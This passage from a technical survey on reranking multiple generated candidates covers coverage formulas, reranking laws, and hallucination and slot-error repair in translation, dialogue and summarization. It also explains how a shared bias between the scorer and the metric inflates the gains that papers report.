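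The make-up of the candidate set also affects the result. Most of Landesberg's candidates came from different models or instructions. In a pilot with 24 prompts, one generator wrote all four answers. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2.2% of the headroom and found the best answer 27.4% of the time, against 25% for a random pick. The pilot is too small for a firm estimate, but it is closer to the usual best-of-k setting than the main test is. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set in the main test raised the captured share from 21% to 67%, because any judge could avoid that answer.

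### When an output simply passes or fails

Sometimes an output is either acceptable or not, like a program that must run correctly. Let p be the probability that one candidate is acceptable. A candidate fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent candidates all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, eight candidates include an acceptable one 94% of the time, but the system still has to find it. Suppose a checker passes 90% of acceptable candidates and 10% of unacceptable ones, and the system picks at random among those that pass. Of every 100 candidates, 27 of the 30 acceptable ones and 7 of the 70 unacceptable ones pass, so a candidate that passes is acceptable with probability 27/34, or 79%. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't change this probability.

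| k | Coverage | Success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 65% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% |

If no candidate passes, the system in this table picks one at random from the whole set. Beyond 16 candidates, success stays near 79%. Cutting the share of bad candidates that pass from 10% to 5% would raise this limit to 89%, while passing every good candidate would raise it only to 81%. The limit also depends on the generator. If only 10% of its candidates are good (p = 0.1), success with the same checker levels off at 50%, because equal numbers of good and bad candidates pass.

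*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about programs that a system rewrites until they pass a set of tests. On two coding benchmarks with incomplete tests, a model's single-try accuracy correlated strongly with its rate of false passes. The paper concludes that no number of retries lets a weak model match the single-try accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar gap in mathematical reasoning, where accuracy by automatic checking stayed above accuracy by manual checking at every number of samples tried.

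### Reranking laws

Farinhas and colleagues reach a more encouraging result under different assumptions. They derive "reranking laws", which describe how fast the rate of unacceptable outputs falls as the number of candidates, k, grows. If each candidate fails independently with probability ε, reranking with a perfect scorer fails with probability ε^k, compared with ε for a random pick.

For an imperfect scorer, they use the Mallows model, a standard statistical model of noisy rankings. In this model, each candidate is less likely to be chosen than the next better one, by a constant factor. If that factor is one half and ε is 0.7, the system fails 49% of the time with four candidates, 27% with eight and 7% with sixteen. A perfect scorer would fail 24%, 6% and 0.3% of the time. As candidates are added, the failure rate in the Mallows model approaches zero, whereas with the checker above it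 never falls below 21%.

The results differ because, in the Mallows model, adding good candidates pushes the bad ones further down the order, where the scorer almost never picks them. The checker passes one bad candidate in ten regardless of how many good ones there are, and a scorer that consistently misses a certain kind of error behaves the same way. Farinhas and colleagues show that a scorer somewhat better than random may not bring failures close to zero. If the chance of selection falls linearly from the best candidate to the worst, the failure rate levels off near ε², which is 49% in this example. In the Zipf–Mandelbrot model, which they also analyze, low-ranked candidates keep a larger chance of selection, so failures still approach zero, but more slowly.

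Independence is the less realistic assumption, because some sources are harder than others. Farinhas and colleagues therefore let the failure rate vary by source according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Even with a perfect scorer, failures then fall only in proportion to k^(−β), where β is one of the distribution's two parameters.

They tested the laws on two tasks, fitting the curves on one part of the data and checking them on another. For code, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 200 programs for each of 400 Python problems, and they chose among the programs by majority vote over the results on one test case. For translation, a 13-billion-parameter model translated English medical sentences into Portuguese, Spanish and Russian, with 50 candidates each, and they compared a quality-estimation metric with minimum Bayes risk decoding.

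The fitted β was about 0.31 for code and 0.46 for translation. At large k, doubling the number of candidates would remove only about 19% of the remaining failures in code and 27% in translation, even with perfect selection. The fitted curve for code implies that about 12% of problems have no correct program among eight candidates. If every problem had the average failure rate, about one in 80,000 would have none.

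The curves fit the results of the real selection methods well, but fit those of the perfect scorer for code less well. The translation results use the metric COMET-22 in place of human judgment, counting a translation as unacceptable if it scored below 0.85. Minimum Bayes risk decoding also used COMET-22 to choose translations, so its lower failure rate is partly a result of being judged by the same metric. Farinhas and colleagues add that there is no simple way to tell in advance whether either ranking model fits a given scorer.

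### Four outputs to compare

A reported gain means little without knowing what the chosen output was compared with. Comparing four outputs for each source shows where a gain comes from: the generator's default output, a random candidate, the scorer's choice and the oracle choice. The default output is what the system would return without reranking, usually the greedy output or the top beam.

A random candidate can be worse than the default, because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word that greedy decoding would avoid. If each word has a 1% chance of being a harmful choice, 39% of 50-word outputs will contain at least one. Part of the scorer's improvement over a random candidate therefore only makes up for the harm done by sampling.

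Suppose the default output for the generator in the first table rates 70 and a random candidate 64. With 16 candidates, the scorer's choice rates 72.8 and the oracle choice 81.7. A paper that compares the scorer's choice with a random candidate would report a gain of 8.8 points, but a user switching from the default output would gain 2.8. With five candidates or fewer, reranking would make the output worse than the default. A better scorer might add up to 8.9 points, the difference between the scorer's choice and the oracle choice.

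Tan and colleagues had four bilingual annotators rate 50 English–Japanese segments for each model size, with 1 and with 1,024 candidates. With more candidates, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44.7 to 67.4 and the 72-billion-parameter model from 69.4 to 74.6. Human reference translations scored 73.5. The single-candidate baseline was sampled at temperature 1, and the paper reports no greedy result, so some of the 7-billion-parameter model's 23-point gain may come from avoiding bad samples. The set of segments is also small, and the 7-billion-parameter model's single output was rated slightly below that of the 3-billion-parameter model.

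*Word-Level Text Unmixing via Evidence-Preserving Ownership Routing with Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rate, where lower is better, for both the selected candidate and the oracle candidate. In its task, several texts have been interleaved word by word, and a model must assign each word to its original text. From "the the volcano erupts chef cooks", it should recover "the volcano erupts" and "the chef cooks". The generator, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, produces candidates with beam search and ranks them by the probability it assigns to each.

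| Output | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Default, beam width 1 | 0.392 |
| Selected from 32 beams | 0.374 |
| Oracle choice from 32 beams | 0.203 |

The wider beam contained candidates with about half the default error rate, but selection achieved less than a tenth of the possible reduction. Every candidate used each word exactly once, so no validity check could have helped. The model was grading its own output, and a separate scorer might do better. Even that might not close the whole gap, because a jumbled text may have more than one plausible reading. Lee and colleagues prove that no selector can outperform the best decision its inputs support. The oracle choice is not bound by this limit because it uses the answer.

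A system that selects from many candidates can be competitive without showing how much the selection contributed. *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation* (Tan and Monz, 2025) describes Kaze-MT, an entry in the Japanese–Chinese contest at WMT25, an annual machine translation conference. An untuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 512 translations of each paragraph at temperature 1. Three quality-estimation metrics ranked them, and the system returned the one with the best average rank. Tan and Monz chose 512 candidates because earlier results showed quality close to that of 1,024 with about half the computation.

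Kaze-MT came fourth of 41 systems on the organizers' automatic metrics, some of which are related to its scorers. Human evaluators placed it in a group spanning ranks 8 to 13. The paper gives no score for the generator's default output, a random candidate or the oracle choice. These rankings therefore compare the whole system with its competitors, but do not show how much of its quality came from the 512 candidates.

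### Diversity against average quality

The formula for graded quality also explains why there is no single best temperature. A higher temperature increases σ, the spread that makes selection useful, but usually lowers μ, the quality of a typical candidate. Suppose candidates have an average of 69 and a standard deviation of 4 at a lower temperature, and an average of 64 and a standard deviation of 10 at a higher one. If the correlation between the scorer's ratings and quality is 0.5, it takes 13 candidates for the higher temperature to give a better selected output on average. It takes five if the correlation is 0.8, and more than a thousand if it is 0.25. A lower temperature is therefore better for a team with a weak scorer or a small budget.

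Some methods try to increase variety without lowering the average. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) compared independent translations with a sequence of drafts, which they produced by keeping earlier drafts in the conversation and repeatedly asking the model to "translate again for a better version". They then used a quality-estimation metric to choose from each pool. The sequential pool was more diverse, and with small budgets its best translations scored higher on all the metrics. Average quality also rose over the first two or three drafts, so the added variety did not lower it at first. After about five drafts the average leveled off or declined, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to later drafts adding less variety.

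Human annotators found translations chosen from 30 sequential candidates more fluent and better in style, but less accurate, than those chosen from 30 independent candidates. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source has less influence as drafts accumulate in the conversation. If so, a scorer for sequential candidates needs to give heavy weight to faithfulness to the source.

### Stopping early

Since later candidates add little, a system can save computation by not generating them. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule called QUIT. It generates translations eight at a time, up to 512, and keeps track of the best score so far. After every eight batches, it stops if the best score has changed by at most 0.001 over those batches.

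Chen and colleagues tested the rule with three translation models on 19 language pairs. The whole process ran 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast as with all 512 candidates when the scorer was a quality-estimation metric, and 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast with minimum Bayes risk decoding. Most quality scores stayed close to those from all 512 candidates, and a few improved. Earlier methods had sped up only the comparison of candidates, which saved little time because most of the time went into generating them. In the minimum Bayes risk experiments, generating 512 candidates took 53.5 seconds per segment on average and comparing them took 1.4 seconds.

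The rule is worse at identifying which sources need more candidates. Chen and colleagues measured how well its signal predicted the change in quality from stopping, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The averages were about 0.16 for quality estimation and 0.36 for minimum Bayes risk decoding.

Chance explains most of the speedup with quality estimation. If candidates arrive in random order, the best of the first 128 is equally likely to be any one of them, so the best score often stays the same for a while whether the source is easy or hard. By this reasoning, the eight-batch rule would stop after about 154 candidates on average, a 3.3-fold saving, even if all sources were equally hard. A version that checks after every four batches would achieve a 7.6-fold saving by chance, and its measured speedups ranged from 7.8 to 9.2. A fixed limit of about 150 candidates would probably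 save nearly as much as the eight-batch rule, but the main results compare QUIT only with methods that generate all 512.

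## Errors that selection removes

Reranking repairs an error when at least one candidate avoids it and the scorer can tell that candidate from the others. Both conditions held for the missing riverside in the Aromi set.

The overall error rate doesn't show whether errors come from random slips, which extra candidates can repair, or from sources on which the generator always fails. Comparing results before and after reranking helps show which case is closer to the truth.

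### Wrong facts and wrong dialogue acts

A dialogue system has to state the right facts and perform the right dialogue act, such as giving an opinion or making a recommendation. Ramirez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) used reranking for both in *Controllable Generation of Dialogue Acts for Dialogue Systems via Few-Shot Response Generation*. In one of their examples, the source lists a video game's name, developer, age rating and excellent reviews. A sentence that praises the game works as an opinion but is a mistake if the system was supposed to ask whether the user has tried it.

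Their main generator was Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It received a prompt with up to ten examples and wrote ten candidates per source. Ramirez and colleagues built six ranking functions from five terms:

- Act: the probability, from a trained classifier, that the candidate performs the requested dialogue act.
- Facts: one minus the slot error rate, which a hand-written script computes.
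- Fluency: the probability of the text according to GPT-2.
- Overlap: the BLEU score, which counts word sequences that two texts share. BLEU normally needs a human-written reference, so they string together the values in the source instead, as in "Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare excellent Sledgehammer Games M for Mature".
- Similarity: Beyond-BLEU, a learned measure of closeness in meaning, applied to the same string.

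The table gives the percentage of perfect outputs, which have the right act and no slot errors according to the same classifier and script used for ranking. The last column gives the number of invented facts that three annotators found in 360 video-game outputs per function.

| Ranking function | Video games | Televisions | Laptops | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act × facts × fluency | 79.2 | 85.4 | 49.3 | 34 |
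| Act × facts × overlap × fluency | 78.3 | 88.2 | 57.3 | 19 |
| Act, then facts, then overlap, then fluency | 85.6 | 98.9 | 81.0 | not listed |
| Act × similarity × fluency | 62.8 | 74.0 | 35.6 | 26 |
| Similarity alone | 60.6 | 90.1 | 61.8 | 40 |
| Overlap alone | 44.2 | 63.5 | 42.4 | 14 |

The third function applies its terms in order of priority. It first keeps the candidates with the requested act. If there are none, it keeps those the classifier labels "other", and if there are none of those either, it keeps the whole set. Among the remaining candidates, it keeps those with the most accurate facts, then those with the highest overlap, and uses fluency to choose between any still left.

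This version did best on all three datasets, although the second function multiplies the same terms. The likely reason is that when the terms are multiplied, high fluency can outweigh a missing fact, as it probably outweighed style in the scores of Suzgun and colleagues. On televisions and laptops, similarity alone beat both of the multiplied scores that included the slot script.

The next table shows the ordered function's results with the best prompt. The "before" figures are averages over all ten candidates, which is the expected result of picking one at random.

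| Dataset | Right act, before → after | Correct facts, before → after | Perfect, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 84.3% → 100% | 76.0% → 94.7% | 37.2% → 85.6% |
| Televisions | 95.9% → 100% | 92.6% → 99.8% | 65.3% → 98.9% |
| Laptops | 99.7% → 100% | 80.7% → 95.9% | 36.4% → 81.0% |

The ordered function ranks fluency and overlap below the act and the facts, so it returns a perfect candidate whenever the set contains one. Its share of perfect outputs therefore equals the coverage measured by these checks. If every video-game source had the same 37.2% chance of a perfect candidate, 99% of sources would have at least one among ten, but only 85.6% did. For laptops, the same calculation gives 99%, and the actual share was 81%. Wrong dialogue acts were occasional errors that selection could avoid, since every source had a candidate with the right act. For some sources, however,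 every candidate with the right act contained a factual error, so no ranking function could have returned a perfect output.

Across all the video-game experiments, reranking raised average fact accuracy from 65.29% to 86.82% and average act accuracy from 62.11% to 91.04%. In the 15 settings with separate before-and-after figures, fact accuracy averages about 70% before reranking and 90% after, so the overall averages must also include weaker settings.

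Ramirez and colleagues also fine-tuned models for comparison. A model fine-tuned on only five examples of each act got 65.6% of the facts right before reranking and 85.7% after. A model with twenty times as many examples got 88.7% without reranking, so selection made up for most of the missing training data in factual accuracy. It made up for less in dialogue acts, which the five-example model got right in 21% of its candidates and 54% of its selected outputs.

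Ramirez and colleagues added the overlap term after a pilot check of the first function's choices showed that the slot script often missed invented facts, while overlap seemed to catch some of them. Adding the term to the product cut the number of invented facts from 34 to 19. Overlap alone left only 14, but fewer than half of the outputs were perfect. Across all the functions, the difference between those with and without the term was not statistically significant. The paper's text also reports a higher average number of invented facts for the functions with overlap. This contradicts the individual counts, so the two averages are probably swapped.

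Newer generators had few errors left after reranking. With the best prompt, 99.4% of GPT-3's reranked outputs for video games were perfect. Two experts checked 100 reranked outputs from ChatGPT and found no mistakes or invented facts. Ramirez and colleagues don't list these models' accuracy before reranking, so it is unclear how much selection contributed.

### Finding omissions from the generator's attention

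Writing a slot script for each new topic takes a lot of work. In *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, Juraska and Walker (2021) took the information from the generator instead. They used T5 and BART, in which one part reads the source and another writes the output. For every token it writes, the writing part assigns weights, called cross-attention, to the source tokens. These weights determine how much each source token influences the next step.

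Their method, SEA-GUIDE, uses three patterns in these weights to track which facts a candidate has stated:

1. Just after the model copies a word from the source, the first layer gives that word a very high weight. SEA-GUIDE marks the fact as stated.
2. Just before the model paraphrases a fact, the lower half of the layers gives it a raised weight. For example, the source word "poor" stands out when the model is about to write "distasteful". SEA-GUIDE marks the fact as probably stated.
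3. When the model is about to end the text, it often gives weight to a fact it has left out. SEA-GUIDE then removes that fact if it was only marked as probably stated.

SEA-GUIDE applies this to ten beams and returns the candidate with the fewest apparent errors, breaking ties by probability. Juraska and Walker compared it with a slot aligner, a set of matching rules that took dozens of hours to write. The table shows slot error rates for T5-small, which has 60 million parameters.

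| Dataset | Greedy search | Beam search | Reranked by attention | Reranked by rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (E2E) | 1.60% | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Video games (ViGGO) | 1.65% | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| Travel and other services (MultiWOZ) | 1.15% | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |

On the restaurant data, beam search had a higher error rate than greedy search, yet reranking the same beam candidates removed almost all the errors. The beams contained an accurate sentence for nearly every source, but the generator often gave a less accurate one a higher probability. Juraska and Walker think errors in the training data caused this.

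When attention patterns are harder to interpret, the scorer limits how many errors reranking can remove. With BART-base on video games, the error rate was 2.02% with beam search, about 1.1% with attention reranking and 0.39% with rule-based reranking. Better selection from the same candidates would therefore have avoided about two thirds of the errors left after attention reranking. SEA-GUIDE's most common mistake concerns yes-or-no facts. For example, it accepted a sentence stating that a game was not available on Linux, although the source listed a Linux version. Juraska and Walker also don't expect SEA-GUIDE to find invented content, because such content has no source token to be linked to.

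All these error rates come from the slot aligner, which does more than search for keywords. For a yes-or-no fact, it also checks for a nearby negation and for a contrast word between the negation and the mention of the fact, so it can classify "no Linux release or multiplayer, but there is Mac support" as positive about the Mac. One of the researchers and another expert reviewed 387 flagged errors by hand and confirmed 95% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset.

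They also annotated samples of 63 to 290 outputs per dataset to find errors that the aligner had missed. For video games, they found an error rate of 2.2% (±1.6 percentage points), while the aligner reported 2.8%. These rates agree reasonably well, but the samples are too small to confirm rates as low as 0.04%. The last column of the table is also less reliable than the others because the same rules chose the outputs and graded them.

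### Translations unrelated to the source

Translation models occasionally produce a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the source. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) report that their model translated a German sentence about mobile phones as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." They call an output a hallucination if it is largely or completely detached from the source, or if it repeats words and phrases senselessly.

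Their repair generates extra candidates only for suspicious translations, meaning those where the generator's average log-probability per token is unusually low. For each one, it produces ten new versions with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during generation but leaves the weights unchanged. It then uses COMET-QE, a quality-estimation metric, to pick one of them. With a threshold that flags about 0.4% of sentences, this adds only about 4% to the number of translations generated.

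Guerreiro and colleagues tested the method on 200 flagged translations from a German–English model with 77 million parameters. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to a third of its original level. Almost all translations that were already correct stayed correct. The researchers conclude that most hallucinations result from "bad luck" during generation rather than a deep defect in the model. Translations completely detached from the source were the hardest to repair, possibly because they echo sentences the model often saw in training.

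COMET-QE detected hallucinations poorly. As a second filter, it would have missed nearly 80% of the hallucinations that low log-probability had caught. But it picked better replacement translations than log-probability did. Detection requires comparing translations of different sentences, while reranking compares translations of the same sentence. COMET-QE was more useful within a source than its results across sources suggested, whereas Landesberg found that chatbot judges did worse within prompts than across them.

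*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) compared three scorers using the same generator on 200 harder sentences, more than half of which had hallucinated translations. ALTI+ uses the generator's internal computations to estimate how much the source contributed to the output. LaBSE compares the meaning of sentences in different languages. Three annotators judged the results.

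| Translation chosen by | Hallucinations | Other errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| COMET-QE | 22% | 24% | 54% |
| ALTI+ | 22% | 29% | 49% |
| LaBSE | 16% | 28% | 56% |

LaBSE left significantly fewer hallucinations than COMET-QE, but the difference in the number of correct translations was too small to be conclusive. LaBSE's choices more often had smaller errors, which a measure of similarity in meaning is less likely to detect. Dale and colleagues also tested the scorers on translations that were already correct. Reranking with ALTI+ slightly lowered their quality according to an automatic metric, while LaBSE and COMET-QE raised it. A scorer like ALTI+, which mainly detects detachment from the source, is therefore safer to use on flagged translations than on all of them.

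### Wrong numbers in summaries

A wrong number in a summary is hard to notice because the sentence around it usually reads well. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) introduces HERMAN, a scorer for dates, amounts of money, percentages and other quantities. HERMAN estimates whether the article supports the quantities in each candidate summary in the beam, then picks the best-supported candidate.

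HERMAN was trained to tell supported quantities in a summary from unsupported ones, using XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The original summaries served as supported examples, and the unsupported examples were made by replacing a quantity in the summary with another of the same type from the article. HERMAN told the two apart with 80% accuracy, but the labels were unreliable. About 55% of XSum summaries contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test set contain one that also appears in the article, so many of the "supported" examples contained quantities that the article may not have supported.

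The human evaluation was small and inconclusive. Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that were very similar except for one quantity, and chose the one more faithful to the article. They all agreed on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the generator's original choice in 7. If they had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. On the other 18 pairs, the majority favored each side in nine. In 21 comparisons, at least two volunteers considered both summaries equally unfaithful, so even when HERMAN improved a number, the summary was often still wrong.

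For an article that reported more than 1,000 cuts to savings rates in a year, HERMAN correctly replaced a summary that had 1,500 with one that had 1,000. But in another case, it replaced a summary that correctly gave a girl's age as three with one that gave it as six. In a third, a tax was rising "to 9.5%", and HERMAN chose a summary with a rise "by 9.5%", which was false even though the number was in the article.

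In summarization, faithful candidates are often available but hard to recognize. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, found that wider beams contained more faithful summaries, although the most probable summary hardly improved. They cite an earlier reranker by Tobias Falke and colleagues, which checked whether each summary followed from the article but increased the number of unfaithful summaries by 3%. Wan and colleagues also found that ranking by a single faithfulness metric often made the results worse on others. They therefore combined several metrics, with weights fitted to human judgments, and the chosen summaries were more faithful according to both automatic metrics and human raters.

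Sometimes every candidate is wrong, and reranking cannot help. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) shows an example in which all five beams reported that the tennis player Venus Williams had died, when the article was about a car accident that led to someone else's death. The paper's method instead checks unfinished beams during the search, by completing each one and estimating whether the article supports it. In this example, none of the resulting beams reported her death.

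### What the repairs cost

In data-to-text generation, reranking seems to reduce fluency only slightly, if at all. With Juraska and Walker's T5-small, reranking by attention gave BLEU scores equal to or slightly above those of ordinary beam search on all three datasets. BLEU is a crude measure of fluency, though. One sentence that SEA-GUIDE accepted describes a game as "pretty bad" and then expresses a wish that it were available on Steam, an online game store. Both facts are right, but they sound odd together. The BLEU scores of Ramirez and colleagues are harder to use because several different ranking functions have exactly the same score, which suggests copying errors in the table.

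A summary can avoid wrong numbers by leaving numbers out. Zhao and colleagues tested this by always choosing the shortest candidate. With BART as the generator, these candidates scored higher than HERMAN's choices on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, but the average number of quantities per summary fell from 0.89 to 0.69. HERMAN's choices averaged 0.92, so it did not gain its scores by removing information.

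Copying is another easy way to be faithful, since a sentence taken word for word from the article is almost always supported by it. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested whether copying explained reported gains in faithfulness. They measured how faithful summaries were at different levels of copying and used the resulting curve as a control. Recent methods did not consistently beat the control at the same level of copying, so at least part of their apparent gain came from copying more.

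Selection can improve faithfulness without favoring copied text if the scorer also rewards new wording. Ladhak and colleagues trained a selector to find summaries that were both faithful and abstractive, meaning worded differently from the source. On two datasets, human evaluators found the selector's choices more faithful than the baseline's, even though they copied less.

A reranker that uses an automatic faithfulness metric may tend to choose copied text even when a good paraphrase is available. Sridhar and Visser had four people rate the faithfulness of 50 summaries from 1 to 5, and their method scored 3.48 against 3.37 for ordinary beam search. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, however, all four automatic metrics scored ordinary beam search higher. The researchers suspect that these metrics give higher scores to summaries that copy more.

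*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that selects individual sentences instead of whole summaries. It splits several candidate summaries into sentences, scores each sentence for relevance and support in the source, and combines the best ones while avoiding repetition. This can produce a faithful summary even if every candidate contains an error. Suppose each summary has three sentences, and each sentence is supported 70% of the time, independently of the others. With four candidates, the chance that at least one whole summary is fully supported is 81%, but the chance of finding a supported version of every sentence is 98%.

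When Wang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to summarize groups of news articles, selecting sentences from different drafts raised the summaries' score on MiniCheck, a model that checks statements against a source, from 60.5 to 83.2. Overlap with the reference summaries fell, but the references are not always faithful to the source. In a blind evaluation, people rated the selected summaries as more consistent with the source, more relevant, clearer and more concise than direct outputs, but slightly less coherent. The method does not rewrite the selected sentences, so neighboring sentences from different drafts can fit together poorly.

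## When the scorer and the metric share features

Some of the gains in the previous sections come from metrics that resemble the scorer. Juraska and Walker used the same slot aligner to choose outputs and to count their errors, and Farinhas and colleagues used COMET-22 both for minimum Bayes risk decoding and for judging the results. This can make a reported gain larger than the real one, for the following reason:

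1. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate tends to raise everything that counts toward the score, including things that have nothing to do with quality.
2. Some of those things also count toward the metric.
3. The metric can therefore rise by more than quality does, and its value alone doesn't show how much of the rise is real.

Suppose a chatbot's answers vary independently in quality and in how confident they sound, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both the scorer and the metric add the two together. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of eight scores lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-8 raises the metric by 1.41 × 1.42 = 2.0. The correlation between the score and quality is 1/√2, or 0.71. By the formula for graded quality, ρσe_k, quality rises by 0.71 × 1 × 1.42 = 1.0, and the other half of the reported gain comes from a more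 confident tone.

Other metrics applied to the same chosen answers would give different results:

| Metric | Rise at k = 8 |
|---|---|
| Quality + confidence (same as the scorer) | 2.0 |
| Quality + half of confidence | 1.5 |
| Quality + an error unrelated to the scorer | 1.0 |
| Quality alone | 1.0 |

The metric in the third row is often wrong about individual answers, but its average rise is correct because its errors are unrelated to how the system chose the answers. A fairly inaccurate metric can therefore still serve as a check, as long as its errors differ from the scorer's.

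Testing the metric on ordinary outputs won't reveal the problem. In this example, its correlation with quality is a fairly high 0.71 among all answers, but only 0.52 among those that best-of-8 selects. If confidence has a correlation of −0.6 with quality and varies twice as much as quality does, best-of-8 even lowers quality by about 0.2 while raising the metric by 2.3.

### Choosing translations by one metric

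*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compared two rerankers on translations of news and talks, with 200 candidates per sentence. The first chose the candidate with the highest score from COMET-QE, the quality-estimation metric that Guerreiro and colleagues used to replace hallucinations. COMET-QE is a version of the learned metric COMET, but it doesn't use a reference translation as COMET does. The second reranker used a weighted sum of four quality-estimation metrics and the generator's log-probability, with weights chosen to give the best COMET scores on separate sentences.

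Annotators rated the translations from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). Each cell lists the generator's default translation, COMET-QE's choice and the tuned sum's choice.

| Dataset | COMET | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 0.580 → 0.601 → 0.628 | 4.28 → 4.19 → 4.33 |
| English–Russian news | 0.536 → 0.621 → 0.644 | 3.62 → 3.25 → 3.65 |
| English–German talks | 0.303 → 0.407 → 0.472 | 3.68 → 3.67 → 3.90 |
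| English–French talks | 0.481 → 0.555 → 0.639 | 3.92 → 3.63 → 4.05 |

Both rerankers had higher COMET scores than the default on all four datasets. The annotators rated COMET-QE's choices below the default on all four, although by only 0.01 on the German talks. They rated the tuned sum's choices above the default on all four, and the difference was statistically significant on both sets of talks.

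In a second study, annotators marked every error in the news translations. For English–Russian, they found 288 major or critical errors in the default translations, 334 in COMET-QE's choices and 186 in the tuned sum's. For English–German, the counts were 139, 204 and 109.

Other automatic metrics would not have settled whether quality had improved. BLEURT, another learned metric, also rose on all four datasets under COMET-QE reranking. BLEU fell on all four, but a drop in BLEU is not a reliable sign of worse output, since it also fell for the tuned sum on both news datasets, where human ratings rose slightly.

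The tuned sum targeted COMET and gained more COMET points than COMET-QE did. A large rise in a shared metric can therefore accompany better or worse translations. The tuned sum probably did better because its five terms make partly different mistakes, so a bad translation rarely scored well on all of them.

The scorer accounts for only part of the fall in the human ratings. The default translations came from beam search with five beams, while the news candidates were random samples, which may have been worse on average. If so, COMET-QE had to make up that difference before it could improve on the default translations. But the tuned sum did make up the difference when choosing from the same samples.

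These results are also a reason to be somewhat cautious about Dale and colleagues' finding that COMET-QE improved translations that were already correct, since that finding relies on an automatic metric. The caution applies less to replacing hallucinations, where human annotators confirmed the improvement and the errors were so gross that even a biased scorer could avoid many of them.

### Why a different metric is not enough

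Researchers often choose translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this prevents metric bias. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 translations of each source text. Kovacs and colleagues chose among them with each of 17 metrics and evaluated the choices with the other metrics. They used quality-estimation metrics directly and reference-based metrics through minimum Bayes risk decoding.

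The table shows what happened when MetricX-QE, a quality-estimation metric, made the choice. The figures are averages over 14 language pairs.

| Evaluated with | Greedy output | Chosen by MetricX-QE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 | Better |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 | Better |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | Better |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 | Better |
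| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.4 | Worse |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 | Worse |
| chrF (matching character sequences) | 57.2 | 49.3 | Worse |

A paper that selected translations with MetricX-QE and evaluated them with XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL could report an improvement on two metrics from a different family. However, the human raters judged these translations worse than the greedy ones.

The human evaluation covered 400 source texts for each of six language pairs. Raters marked errors and classified them by type, and the same rater assessed all the translations of a text. Choosing translations with a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in four cases, including MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam and MetricX for Chinese–English.

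In one example, a Chinese source sentence says that a seller has not shipped an item but can ship it in the afternoon. Reranking with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL selected a translation saying that the seller does not have the item in stock, which the rater counted as a serious error. Both metrics still scored this translation better than the greedy one when they evaluated it against the human reference.

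Kovacs and colleagues think selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that current generators leave little room to improve fluency. In their data, single-metric selection generally improved fluency for languages with plenty of training data but increased accuracy errors for most language pairs. They also considered whether the metrics had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, but found no clear effect.

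The large rise in human ratings that Tan and colleagues found conflicts with this less than it seems to, because they compared against a random sample rather than greedy output.

Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each of several metrics, some learned and some based on matching words or characters, and picked the candidate with the best average rank. The chosen translations had significantly fewer or less serious errors than the greedy translations and were the best of all systems tested in five of the six language pairs. Only one person rated each translation, and all the candidates came from one generator, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other systems.

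In the chatbot example, averaging helps when the scorers respond to different features besides quality. If one scorer's score is quality plus confidence and a second's is quality plus an unrelated feature, choosing by the average of the two scores raises quality by 1.2 at k = 8 instead of 1.0. With four such scorers, the gain is 1.3. If all four respond to confidence equally, averaging them changes nothing.

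### How far the distortion spreads

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. They point out that evaluating with a second metric works only if the two metrics have nothing in common beyond their agreement with human judgment. This is unlikely in translation, because most learned metrics have similar designs and training data.

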